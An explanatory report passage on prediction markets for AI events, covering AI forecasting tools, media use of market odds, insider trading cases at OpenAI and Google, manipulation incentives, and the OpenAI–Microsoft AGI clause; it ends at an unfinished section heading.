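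AI forecasters weaken the argument for building new markets. FutureSearch took five minutes and charged $8 to estimate the chance that US respiratory infections would halve by 2040, whereas a market sponsor might have to offer traders thousands of dollars to correct one price. An AI also doesn't need anyone to take the other side of a bet, and users can ask it about what they care about instead of a proxy question that an exchange can settle.

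Nobody knows how accurate the answers are on questions like these. FutureSearch gave 7%, Preseen gave 8.8% and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, but agreement doesn't prove accuracy, especially between systems built on similar chatbots. Both companies' systems also put the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI, enforced by monitoring data centres, at about 1% or 2%. The blogger, who supports such a treaty, doubted that the systems were reliable on so unusual a question, but admitted that he was rejecting them the first time they challenged his views. Metaculus now has its own tool, Autocast, which will forecast anything. *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections* describes a livestream in which Hanania and a Metaculus employee discussed whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100, a forecast that no one will be able to score for decades.

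AI systems that make forecasts have been tested least on the questions where new markets would be most useful. Like everyone else, they have underestimated AI progress. About a year ago they did much worse on conditional questions, such as what would happen to the economy if a particular party won, than on ordinary ones. Instructing them to assume fast progress doesn't help, because they raise all their estimates without working out the consequences.

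Markets full of AI traders may fail to reveal the right answer. In the hardest version of Galanis's experiment with private clues, weaker models often pushed the price close to certainty on the wrong answer, while stronger ones tended to leave it near 50 cents. A price near 50 cents has a better Brier score, 0.25 instead of nearly 1, but it still doesn't tell a reader which answer is right.

### How the odds reach the public

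Most people who see market odds don't trade. In a February 2026 poll of 1,000 likely voters for the investment firm Paradigm, 36% said they used prediction markets, and 19% said they only looked at the odds (Bashir, 2026). Paradigm (2026) weighted the answers to match the expected electorate.

Television and newspapers reach many more people. Kalshi is CNN's official prediction-market partner, and the network has a segment called "The Odds" that often uses Kalshi's prices, according to Fortune (2026). Polymarket has an exclusive agreement covering The Wall Street Journal and two of its sister publications. CJR's *The Problem with Binding News and Prediction Markets* (2026) dates the start of the rush of such deals to November 2025.

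Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, measured which prediction-market prices get into the news. They collected 6,990 English-language articles from 2024 and 2025 that mentioned prediction markets, found 1,582 sentences that quoted odds, and matched 918 of them to specific markets. They also identified 44,976 occasions when concentrated, one-sided trading moved a Polymarket price by at least five points. In the days after such a move, journalists quoted the affected market about 33% more often than usual. The same news may have caused both the trading and the articles, so this doesn't show that journalists were reacting to the price. A market's existing prominence predicted quotation far better than the size of the move did.

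The two researchers then estimated the cost of getting a manipulated price into the news by dividing the money that usually accompanies a five-point move by the share of such moves that journalists quote within a week. For example, if a move takes $50,000 and journalists quote 6% of such moves, the estimate is about $830,000. Their estimates were between $0.7 million and $1 million at every level of market prominence, because obscure markets are cheap to move but seldom quoted.

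AI markets may be an exception. Only about $9,000 was available to trade against in Polymarket's AGI contract in June, so a small sum could have moved its price a long way. But AGI is much more newsworthy than the subjects of most thinly traded markets, and outlets do put AI odds in their headlines, as 24/7 Wall St. did with the 6% chance that the AI bubble would burst. Free Systems' *When Predictions Become News* recommends that broadcasters ignore prices from markets where little money is on offer, which would rule out most AI contracts. The newsletter's author consults for an investor in Kalshi.

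Other traders may not quickly correct a manipulated price. In 2012 a large order on the exchange Intrade raised Mitt Romney's price by about eight cents before the price fell back. But when Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, moved the prices of 817 markets at random, the effect was still there 60 days later, according to Galanis's summary. Traders may not have noticed the changes, or they may have thought the new prices reflected information they didn't have.

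### Do odds change beliefs, or only confidence?

Seeing a probability can change what people think will happen and how sure they feel. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, measured both, using election forecasts based on polls instead of market prices. They showed 4,151 Americans an imaginary Senate race and randomly presented the same polling as a candidate's expected share of the vote, chance of winning, or both. A 55% vote share corresponded to an 87% chance of winning.

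| What respondents saw | Average vote share they expected | Average chance of winning they estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

Respondents who saw the 87% figure put the candidate's chances at 70%, which was below the figure they saw but about 10 points above the other group's estimate. But they expected a landslide. Across all versions of the race, people who saw a chance of winning were also surer who would win than people who saw a vote share, by 7 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Part of the effect is confusion, since 8.6% of those who saw only a chance of winning reported it as the vote share.

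Readers of AI odds could easily make the same mistake. A 97% price for Google to have the top model at the end of November implies that Google is very likely to stay ahead for a few days. A lead of a few Arena points could produce that price, yet a reader might conclude that Google's model is far better than its rivals.

The researchers also tested behaviour in a game with 1,171 players. Each player could pay $1 to vote for their team, and won or lost $2 depending on whether the team won. When the displayed chance of winning was 20 points from 50%, players voted 3.4% less often, and when it was 40 points from 50%, they voted 6.9% less often. Changes in the displayed vote share had no detectable effect.

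The effects are smaller in real elections. Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2017), in *One in a Million*, gave voters different poll results during the 2010 elections for US governors. According to Free Systems' summary, the polls changed voters' beliefs about how close the race was but barely changed turnout. In another experiment, researchers told some voters in a re-run Massachusetts race that the original vote had ended in a tie, but this also barely raised turnout.

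Odds might influence people more by changing what they think others believe than by changing their own views. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that a public price gives everyone the same number to organise their expectations around, even if it persuades nobody directly. Its example is the price on Joe Biden withdrawing from the 2024 election, which rose from about 19% before his debate with Donald Trump to roughly 50% the next day. Politicians and donors could all see the price and knew that others could too. This is plausible, but the debate was also public, so the example can't separate the effect of the price from that of the debate.

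In a survey of likely voters, more than a third said they would have less confidence in an election if the result differed from the market odds, according to Democracy Docket's *Election officials warn of the casino-ification of voting* (2026). They may not actually react that way. Their answer suggests that many of them misunderstand the odds, because an event priced at 30% should happen three times in ten.

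None of these studies covered AI. Voters' minds are probably hard to change because most already support a party, and a market price might have more influence on people with no settled opinion on when AGI will arrive. The closest comparison may be a 2023 study by Cerf and colleagues, cited in Asterisk, which found that taking part in a prediction market on climate outcomes made people more willing to support costly climate policies. But its participants were traders, who have much more reason to study the evidence than people who see a percentage on the news.

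## Can people inside AI companies profit from or influence the outcomes?

Employees of AI companies can profit from event contracts by trading on something they know before the public does, such as a launch date, or by changing the outcome so that their bet wins. All the known cases at AI companies involve inside knowledge, and somebody at OpenAI has already lost their job over one.

### Suspicious bets on OpenAI

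OpenAI dismissed an employee in February 2026. The company had investigated and concluded that the person misused its confidential information on prediction markets such as Polymarket, according to Gizmodo's summary of a WIRED report. OpenAI did not name the person or disclose the trades.

WIRED also cited an analysis by Unusual Whales, a company that tracks unusual trading, which flagged 77 positions in 60 Polymarket wallets, the pseudonymous cryptocurrency accounts people use to trade there. According to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026), the bets were on the launches of products such as GPT-5, the video generator Sora and a web browser, and on Sam Altman's future as chief executive. Hours before OpenAI unveiled the browser, bets from 13 new wallets totaled more than $309,000. Another new wallet made over $16,000 from betting that Altman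 would return after OpenAI's board removed him in November 2023, and then became inactive.

Dubach's *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* describes a second analysis with similar results. The start-up Compound AI used AI agents to search Polymarket's records, and they found accounts "oddly good" at predicting OpenAI's launch dates, including at least one that traded only on OpenAI events.

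### What the wallets can prove

Anyone can see when a Polymarket wallet first traded, what it bought and how much it paid, but not who owns it. The 13 new wallets could belong to 13 people or to one. An owner could be an OpenAI employee, a friend of one, a supplier, or a journalist who had early notice of the launch. Unusual Whales also has a commercial interest in finding insiders. In January it launched a product, in partnership with Polymarket, that flags such trades for paying customers (Kirui, 2026, *Unusual Whales Extends Insider Radar to Prediction Markets With “Unusual Predictions”*).

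Some suspicious trades look less suspicious when you work out the price paid. In October 2025 a new wallet bet $40,000 that OpenAI would launch a browser by the end of the month and made $7,000, according to Gizmodo's *Tracking Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Turning Into a Business*. That means it paid an average of about 85 cents for each contract that paid out $1. Unless the wallet's own buying had pushed up the price, most traders already expected the launch. If 85 cents was a fair price, an outsider making the same bet would have had an 85% chance of winning.

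Wins at low prices are better evidence of insider trading. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a research group, studied bets of at least $2,500 on military events at 35 cents or less. In *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*, it reports that more than half of them won. If the prices had been right, at most 35% should have won.

Suppose that exactly half of these bets win, that insiders always win, and that everyone else pays 35 cents and wins 35% of the time. Then insiders placed 23 of every 100 bets, and outsiders won 27 of the other 77. The overall record would be strong evidence of insider trading, but an accusation against a randomly chosen winner would more likely be false than true. If outsiders had instead paid 20 cents on average and won 20% of the time, three-quarters of the winners would be insiders.

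Repeated wins make luck a less likely explanation. The group's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* looks for wallets that bet on very few topics and win more than 75% of their long shots. A wallet that made four such bets at 35 cents would have to win all four to pass that threshold, which would happen by luck about 1.5% of the time. But someone trading on a secret needs only one bet, and can open a new wallet for the next secret.

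The largest study, by Gómez-Cram and colleagues, covers 1.72 million Polymarket accounts. They found that 3.14% of the accounts were responsible for most of the movement of prices towards the right answer (summarised in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, 2026). They also identified 1,950 accounts, about one in 900, that may have traded on secret information, though skilled forecasters can also win more often than luck would allow.

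### The Google prosecution

Investigators can prove more than wallet analysts can, because they can combine trades with an employer's records and payments. In May 2026, US prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, he used an internal tool marked "Google Confidential" to see data about Google's annual list of popular searches. He then risked about $2.75 million on related Polymarket contracts between mid-October and early December 2025, and made about $1.2 million. These are allegations, and his lawyers have asked the court to dismiss the case.

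One of his alleged long shots was a bet that the musician D4vd would make the list, according to Reuters' *US charges Google engineer with insider trading on Polymarket* (2026). The contracts had nothing to do with AI, but the case shows how much someone at a technology company might stake on a minor corporate announcement. Google has put him on leave. It said the tool was available to all employees, according to 560 The Answer's *Google employee charged with using confidential search data*, so many people could have known the answer.

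National Law Review's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* lists four CFTC enforcement actions, none involving an AI product. Besides the Google case, they concern a soldier who allegedly bet on the capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, a White House teleprompter operator who bet on the president's words, and a former congressman who bet on his own attendance at a speech. In September, a KPMG employee also reportedly faced charges over bets on the firm's audit clients (Tupikova, 2026, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*).

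### When a bet on a secret is illegal

Trading on a secret is not automatically illegal in these markets. Company insiders who trade their employer's shares on secret information breach a duty to its shareholders. An event contract has no shareholders, so the CFTC has to show that the trader misused the information in breach of a duty to its source. This is called misappropriation, and the CFTC prosecutes it under Rule 180.1, its general ban on fraud. An OpenAI engineer who bet on a launch date after promising to keep it confidential would probably be covered by this rule.

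By the same reasoning, OpenAI itself could bet on its own launch date without misappropriating anything, because the information would be its own. It could still break the law by misleading the market. For example, former congressman George Santos traded on whether he would attend the 2026 State of the Union address and made misleading public statements about it. The CFTC treated this as manipulation, and he agreed to give up $17,570 in profits and pay a $17,500 penalty, according to Legal 500's *Prediction Markets And Market Misconduct* (2026).

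Rule 180.1 applies to event contracts only if they count as "swaps", which generally means the event must have possible economic consequences. On 26 October 2026 a federal court in New York allowed the case against the soldier, Gannon Van Dyke, to go to trial. It ruled that the law covers misappropriation but left the question about swaps for the trial, according to Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026). The launch of a major AI model has more obvious economic consequences than a list of popular searches, so a defendant who had bet on a launch would find it harder to argue that the contract was not a swap.

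The other question is whether US law applies to trades made abroad. Spagnuolo's lawyers argue that it doesn't apply to his. Prosecutors reply that Google is an American company and that some of the people he traded with were in the United States, although Polymarket was supposed to block them. The answer matters for AI companies with staff in several countries.

Even where the law clearly applies, the financial penalties can be modest. The teleprompter operator, Gabriel Perez, gave up $107,539 in profits, paid a further $65,000 and accepted a three-year trading ban. With the same profits and financial penalties, cheating would make money on average if the chance of being caught were below 62%, so deterrence must also rely on the threat of prison or dismissal.

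### The exchanges' and companies' own rules

Kalshi's rules go further than federal law. They bar people from trading on an event if they have secret information about it, are in a position to get it, or can influence the outcome directly or indirectly. Kalshi therefore doesn't have to show that a trader used a secret. If a tool open to all of Google's employees contains the answer, the rules would bar all of them from that market. Read literally, the ban on indirect influence would even cover a trader who votes on Arena.

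Kalshi enforces these rules by checking suspicious traders against social media and employment records. It opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and more than that in the first quarter of 2026, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026). In one case, an editor for the YouTube star MrBeast traded about $4,000 on his employer's videos with "near-perfect" success. Kalshi suspended him for two years and fined him $20,000, and his employer fired him, the Associated Press (2026) reported. In October, Kalshi hired a former FBI agent to run its first anti-money-laundering team, according to KJZZ's *Kalshi taps former FBI agent to fight against money laundering* (2026).

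Polymarket's international site has more difficulty because its traders are anonymous. Polymarket says it monitors suspicious activity and has referred dozens of wallets to the authorities, according to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales*.

OpenAI forbids employees from using confidential information for personal gain, "including in prediction markets". This rule is narrower than Kalshi's, because an employee could claim to have relied on public rumours. Many employers have no rule that mentions event contracts. Nick Roos, a federal prosecutor, has warned that a ban on buying company shares may not cover event contracts, and that firms that can monitor brokerage accounts may not be able to see employees' bets.

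### Could insider bets inform the public?

If the purpose of a market is to reveal what people know, insiders are its most useful traders. An employee who knows about a launch and buys Yes raises the price, which gives everyone else accurate information. In October 2024, hours before Iran attacked Israel, six new wallets bought Yes on a strike at prices as low as 10 cents and made about $1.2 million, according to *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026). Anyone watching the price might have had some warning of the attack.

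The argument is especially appealing for AI because, as Nolan (2026) observes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. A market would let employees reveal a problem anonymously and be paid for it.

A contract can only pay out on something that becomes public. Suppose a company has had a serious accident with a model, and a contract pays Yes if it discloses one by the end of the year. An employee who knows about the accident and knows that managers intend to hide it could expect to profit by buying No. The price would fall and outsiders would worry less, even though the accident had happened. A bet also can't explain what went wrong, and a sceptic could dismiss it as a rich person's hunch. The employee could instead give the details to a regulator or a journalist.

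Insiders also drive other traders away. Suppose outsiders give a launch a 20% chance, and someone posts offers to buy and sell contracts on it. If one trade in ten comes from an insider who knows the answer, and everyone else buys or sells at random, the person posting offers breaks even by buying at 17 cents and selling at 23. If half the trades come from insiders, the break-even prices are 8 and 43 cents. An outsider buying a contract would then pay more than twice what it was worth, so many outsiders would leave. Insiders would make up more of the remaining trades, which would widen the gap again. A few insiders may improve a market's forecasts, but if they become common, they may have nobody left to trade with.

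The prices also reveal information that is kept secret for good reason. When a likely insider bet on American military action against Iran hours before the strikes of June 2025, a bot followed with $200,000 and another large trader with $100,000. A rival of OpenAI could watch for similar trades and bring forward its own launch. The general public benefits less. *ForesightFlow* (2026), which proposes a score for detecting informed trading and mentions several OpenAI launches as examples, finds that such trades are much harder to recognise as they happen than to identify afterwards.

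Finally, betting gives employees a financial reason to keep quiet. An employee who is still buying Yes on a launch wants the news kept secret, because it would raise the price. One who has bet that an accident won't be disclosed wants it to stay hidden until the contract expires, which is a serious problem if their job is to report accidents.

David Miller, who runs enforcement at the CFTC, argues that insider trading harms the people whose information the trader stole. By that reasoning, a company hiding a danger deserves as much protection as one guarding a launch date. The public gains little from learning a launch date a few hours early and would gain much more from learning about a hidden danger, but in such cases the contract may be misleading.

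### Betting on something you can change

The second way to profit is to cause or prevent the event. Santos had complete control over the outcome because he could decide whether to attend. Economists call this outcome manipulation, and they have studied it in the internal markets that some companies use to forecast things such as whether a project will finish on time. An employee may be able to bet that a project will be late and also cause the delay.

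Suppose an event has probability π if the insider does nothing. The insider holds n Yes contracts, bought at price m, and can raise the probability by x at a personal cost of kx²/2. The cost includes effort and the risk of getting caught, and k is larger when the event is harder to influence. The insider's expected profit is

n × (π + x − m) − kx²/2

The expected profit is highest when x = n/k, so someone who holds more contracts will interfere more. If the other traders suspect nothing, the price equals π and the expected profit is n²/(2k).

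Suppose a manager could raise the chance of an on-time launch by 10 points at a cost of $1,000, which makes k $200,000. With 5,000 contracts, the manager would raise the chance by 2.5 points and expect to gain about $60. With 50,000 contracts, the manager would raise it by 25 points and expect to gain $6,250, a hundred times the profit from ten times as many contracts. A position limit that halves the largest allowed bet therefore cuts the profit from manipulation to a quarter, unless the manager can get round it by using several accounts.

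Manipulation is profitable only if other traders don't expect it. If they expected the manager to add 25 points, the price would already be 25 cents higher, so the manager would pay $12,500 more for the 50,000 contracts and lose $6,250 overall.

Delaying a launch is usually easier than speeding it up. One engineer can't make a model ready by Friday, but one who reports a serious fault might stop its release. An employee who bet against a launch by a certain date would have a reason to exaggerate a fault, and one who bet on it would have a reason to ignore one. Ignoring a fault is more dangerous, and it is harder to detect because the employee doesn't have to do anything.

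### How much a bet could earn

Many employees of AI companies own shares, whose value also depends on what the company does. The table compares several bets with an imaginary employee's $2 million of shares. The last column gives the rise in the share price that would earn the employee as much as each bet.

| Bet | Money staked | Profit | Equivalent rise in share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wallet, OpenAI browser | $40,000 | $7,000 | 0.35% |
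| Kalshi's 2024 limit per strike, at 50 cents | $25,000 | $25,000 | 1.25% |
| 13 new wallets, if they paid 85 cents | $309,000 | about $55,000 | 2.7% |
| OpenAI announces AGI, buying all of June's available $9,000 at 12 cents | $9,000 | $66,000 | 3.3% |
| Google engineer (alleged) | $2.75 million | $1.2 million | 60% |

The profits are small compared with what an employee could lose. If dismissal cost this person $500,000 in unvested shares, the browser bet would be worth making only when the chance of getting caught was below 1.4%. If one person was behind all 13 wallets, that threshold would be about 10%. Senior staff with large shareholdings therefore have little reason to cheat, unless they are confident of getting away with it or don't think about the odds.

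Many people know a company's secrets without owning its shares. Contractors, auditors, advertising agencies and outside testers may learn a launch date weeks in advance. $7,000 could matter to them, and the company has less power to punish them.

Contracts on release dates are the most exposed to trading on secret information. They are bets on whether something will happen by a given date, and *Information Leakage at Population Scale* reports that 87.5% of documented insider cases on Polymarket involve contracts of this form. Few people can change a release date on their own, so manipulating the outcome is a smaller concern.

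Manipulation is a bigger concern for the monthly contracts on Arena's top model. When two companies are a few points apart, the winner may depend on whether one releases a new model on 30 November or 2 December. The team that chooses the date might lose almost nothing by moving it, so k is small, and Polymarket's main contract is busy enough for a trader to build a large position. Companies already have other reasons to chase a high ranking, and an unusual release date would not attract much suspicion.

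An announcement of AGI would be even easier to change, since an executive would only have to choose different words. But the $66,000 in the table assumes that every available contract cost 12 cents, when the price would have risen with each purchase. An executive whose shares were worth tens of millions would care far more about how investors and business partners reacted than about a trading profit. If trading on AGI grew to the size of the Arena markets, a less wealthy spokesperson might be tempted.

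The contracts on Anthropic's stock-market valuation are too small to affect the outcome. Polymarket's traders had exchanged only a few hundred thousand dollars by early November, whereas a 1% change in the value of a $1.5 trillion company is $15 billion. But insiders could still profit from what they know. Bankers learn the likely price before the public does, and Kalshi has a contract on which bank will lead the offering, which the banks' own employees can know in advance.

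## Do bets and prices change what developers and regulators decide?

Few people can change an AI outcome to win a bet, but many executives and officials who never trade can see the prices. They might learn something from a price, raise money because it is high, or feel pressure when journalists report it. Some companies have also written AI milestones into private agreements, so that declaring a milestone moves money without a betting exchange. The evidence of an effect on decisions is best for these agreements, while the evidence for public odds consists mostly of arguments about what could happen.

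### Learning from a price

People outside AI already use market prices to make decisions. Economists call the result a feedback effect, because the price then influences the thing it measures. Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009) summarise the evidence in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*. Boards are more likely to replace a chief executive when the share price is low. Managers sometimes cancel a takeover when their own company's shares fall on the news. Bank supervisors in the United States make substantial use of market prices to judge a bank's health, and a 2002 law requires the Securities and Exchange Commission to consider share-price swings when it decides which companies' disclosures to review.

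Some of this may be coincidence, since poor results can both lower the share price and get the chief executive fired. But the law on disclosures clearly directs a regulator to look at prices.

Share prices would be less useful to an AI regulator because they combine everything that affects a company's profits, and a model could seriously harm outsiders without costing its developer much. An event contract on a serious incident would separate that risk from the other influences on profits, but the most heavily traded AI contracts are about who leads a ranking.

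### When acting on a price makes it wrong

Suppose an exchange listed a liquid contract that pays $1 if a particular model causes a serious incident next year. Everyone agrees that the risk is 60% if the regulator does nothing and 10% if it restricts the model. The regulator has promised to restrict the model if the price exceeds 30 cents.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a harm occurs, and a regulator steps in only when the price is above 30 cents, which cuts the risk from 60% to 10%. No price then matches the contract's expected value. At any price above 30 cents, the regulator steps in and the contract is worth only 10 cents. At 30 cents or less, the regulator does nothing and the contract is worth 60 cents.

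The regulator could avoid the contradiction by responding gradually. If it set the probability of intervention equal to the price, the contract would trade at 40 cents, because a 40% chance of intervention leaves a risk of 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 60%, or 40%. But the regulator would then leave a very dangerous model alone 60% of the time. Once it inferred from the price that the model was dangerous, it would want to break its rule and intervene for certain. If traders expected that, the price would fall to 10 cents.

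Bond and colleagues study a regulator that has no fixed trigger and tries to infer the danger from the price. In their model, traders know the true state of a company, while the regulator has only a rough estimate. To apply this to AI, suppose restricting a model cuts the risk of an incident by 20 points, and the regulator wants to restrict it only if the risk would otherwise be above 30%. A price of 25 cents could then arise in two ways. The risk may be 25%, with traders expecting the regulator to leave the model alone, or it may be 45%, with traders expecting the regulator to cut it to 25%.

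The regulator can tell which is true from its own tests if they are accurate enough. With errors of up to 8 points, a model with a 25% risk gives readings between 17% and 33%, and one with a 45% risk gives readings between 37% and 53%. With errors of up to 15 points, a reading of 35% fits both. In general, the error has to be smaller than half the effect of the intervention. If it is much larger, there is no stable price in Bond and colleagues' economic model, which they interpret as dealers refusing to quote a price because they would lose money. So even a market whose traders know everything can't replace a regulator's own inspectors.

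There is evidence from banking that prices reflect expected rescues. One study found that when supervisors gave a weak bank an unexpectedly poor rating, the price of its debt rose, presumably because investors expected the supervisors to make the bank safer.

### Ways round the problem

Bond and colleagues propose a second contract, which pays $1 if the regulator intervenes. In the example above, an incident price of 25 cents means a 25% risk if the intervention contract trades near zero, and a 45% risk if it trades near $1. They prove that the regulator can learn what it needs to know from the two prices together, no matter how poor its own information is.

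An exchange has to be able to verify the intervention. A public order to withdraw a model would qualify, but a private phone call that persuades a developer to delay a launch would not. There would also need to be two liquid markets, and nobody has created one yet.

The regulator could instead publish its own test results before trading starts. This helps if the results are reasonably accurate, but not if the regulator knows very little. Bond and colleagues warn that a bank may give supervisors less access if it knows they will publish their findings. AI developers could react the same way, and regulators depend on them for access to unreleased models.

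Traders also gain less from finding bad news when decision makers react to prices. Suppose a trader discovers that the risk of an incident is 60% while the contract costs 20 cents. If nobody reacts, the trader expects to make 40 cents on each contract. If the purchases alert the regulator and it cuts the risk to 10%, the trader expects to lose 10 cents. Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang show in *Feedback Effects* that when managers learn from the share price and fix problems, selling on bad news becomes less profitable, so share prices reflect bad news less than good news. Bond and Goldstein (2015) conclude in *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices* that a government sometimes does best to commit to relying less on prices.

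A known trigger also gives some people a reason to push the price. Suppose a developer expects to lose $100 million if the regulator delays its launch, and tries to hold the incident contract at 29 cents when the true risk is 60%. If other traders spend $1 million on Yes at that price, someone has to pay about $2.4 million for the matching No contracts and can expect to lose about $1.1 million on them, far less than the delay would cost the developer. A rival could push the price the other way to provoke an intervention. Kalshi's rules would bar the developer from trading on its own incident, but a friendly investor might make the trades instead.

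### Share prices and spending on AI

A developer that needs outside money for chips and data centres can build only what investors will fund. Share prices therefore affect AI development even if executives learn nothing from them. These prices can be higher than what any investor thinks the shares are worth in the long run.

Harrison and Kreps (1978) explained how speculation can push an asset's price above what any investor would pay to hold it forever. Investors have to disagree, and pessimists must be unable to sell short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) lists many later papers that build on the idea.

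Suppose a share will pay $100 if an AI company succeeds and nothing if it fails. A benchmark result will come out next year, and everyone thinks it is equally likely to be good or bad. Enthusiasts will put the chance of success at 80% after a good result and 20% after a bad one. Sceptics think the benchmark is meaningless and will stay at 50% either way. Today both groups put the chance at 50%, so both think the share is worth $50 to someone who holds it to the end.

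But after a good result, enthusiasts will pay $80 for it, and after a bad one, sceptics will still pay $50. Anyone who buys today can therefore expect to sell for $65 on average next year, so $65 is today's price if both groups have enough money and don't mind risk. The extra $15 is the value of being able to resell to whichever group is more optimistic, which is the enthusiasts after good news and the sceptics after bad news. If sceptics could easily sell short, they would do so at $80 and push the price back towards $50.

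Now suppose the company can spend $60 on data centres to expand its business by one share's worth. Everyone agrees that the expansion is worth only $50 in the long run. But the company can sell the new share for $65, which leaves its existing owners $5 better off, so it builds. Brunnermeier and colleagues cite Bolton, Scheinkman and Xiong (2006), among others, on this kind of overinvestment. Whether it leaves people worse off is a separate question.

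AI meets some of this theory's conditions. Investors disagree about its future, and each new model gives them more to disagree about. Shares in private companies are hard to sell short, which raises the premium, but they are also hard to resell, which reduces it. A stock-market listing makes both easier. Anthropic's listing could therefore raise or lower the premium on its shares, depending on how quickly short sellers can find shares to borrow.

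There are also reasons to doubt that the theory applies to AI. High prices don't prove that a premium exists, because someone who expects AI to do most of the world's paid work might pay them and never sell. Nobody can observe investors' private estimates to check. Companies that pay for data centres out of their profits don't have to sell expensive shares to build them. The work by Brunnermeier and colleagues is theoretical and older than the current boom, so it explains why prices might inflate AI spending but doesn't estimate how much they have.

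Investment can help make a forecast come true, unlike the regulator's response to an incident contract. If investors expect rapid progress and pay for more computing power, developers can train better models, and progress may speed up. The high prices will then look justified, though the money might have done more elsewhere.

Sam Altman has given the most direct evidence that investors' expectations could affect safety. In 2026 he said that OpenAI would not go public until it could make confident claims about the safety of its models, because a listing now could pressure it to put investors first (Mint, *Sam Altman Reveals Why OpenAI Is Staying Private*, 2026). A chief executive's view of his own incentives deserves some weight, but this one is also convenient for him. OpenAI is seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and those investors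 will have expectations too.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Few people trade the exchanges' contracts on OpenAI announcing AGI, but Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI under agreements that, until April 2026, included a clause changing their terms if OpenAI achieved AGI. The clause worked much like an event contract, with a milestone, a large payoff, and a rule for deciding whether the milestone had been reached, which the two companies repeatedly rewrote.

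| Terms | How the companies would decide that AGI had arrived | What would change for Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Early agreements | OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide | Its licences would not cover AGI |
| 2023 agreement, as reported | OpenAI would need systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits | Not reported separately |
| October 2025 | OpenAI would declare AGI and an independent expert panel would verify it | Its share of OpenAI's revenue, its exclusive rights and its access to research methods would end |
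| April 2026 | No test | Nothing |

The clause dates from 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and make Microsoft its preferred partner for selling them. It was originally meant to keep a potentially powerful technology out of commercial use, according to a Financial Times report summarised by The Decoder. VentureBeat reported that the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board would determine when the company had "attained AGI", which OpenAI defined as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board would therefore have judged a claim that could free OpenAI from its obligations to Microsoft.

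A later version used a financial test. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report on the 2023 agreement, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits it had promised its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. This looks more precise than the earlier definition, but somebody would still have had to judge whether the systems were able to earn that much.

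The clause gave the companies opposing interests, because a declaration of AGI would have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's future products. Altman believed OpenAI was close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could achieve it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Futurism. Both may have been sincere, but each man's view also suited his company.

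OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft also seems to have affected what OpenAI published. In late 2024, OpenAI researchers had nearly finished a paper called "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", and the company had hired a copy editor for it. WIRED's sources, quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Definition of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), said that people inside OpenAI gave the Microsoft partnership as one reason to hold the paper back. A published scale might have made it harder for OpenAI to claim that it had reached AGI, and the threat of that claim was useful in negotiations. The sources were anonymous, and there may have been other reasons for the delay, but this is the best evidence that a financial agreement about an AI milestone changed a developer's behaviour.

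Microsoft (2025) announced the next version of its agreement with OpenAI in October 2025. An expert panel now had to verify any declaration of AGI, so OpenAI could no longer decide alone. The stakes were also lower, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models made after AGI. It would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Its share of OpenAI's revenue would also end when the panel verified AGI. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* put that share at roughly 20%, so verification would save OpenAI about $2 billion for every $10 billion of revenue. The newsletter also noted that nobody had explained how the panel would work or which definition of AGI it would use.

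In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement, published by OpenAI, that the definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it were unchanged. They also said the revenue share remained in place. Two months later they rewrote the agreement again. Microsoft announced that OpenAI will pay it a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and that Microsoft will keep a non-exclusive licence through 2032. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison inferred from the wording that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* stated that it had been removed. According to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed this at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, saying there was "no contractual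 AGI triggering anymore" and calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

At the same briefing, Brockman said that he personally thought "we're there". Since April, OpenAI can no longer escape its payments to Microsoft by declaring AGI, so he could say this without starting a dispute over billions of dollars. The change matters to people who trade contracts on an OpenAI announcement of AGI. OpenAI has one less reason to make a formal claim, but it can use the word more freely, which makes ambiguous statements like Brockman's more likely.

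Microsoft said the new terms gave both companies greater predictability. Both apparently preferred to know what they owed each other rather than keep betting on a milestone they defined differently. The clause affected how they bargained and probably what OpenAI published, but these accounts contain no evidence that it changed which models OpenAI built or when it released them.

### Odds as political pressure

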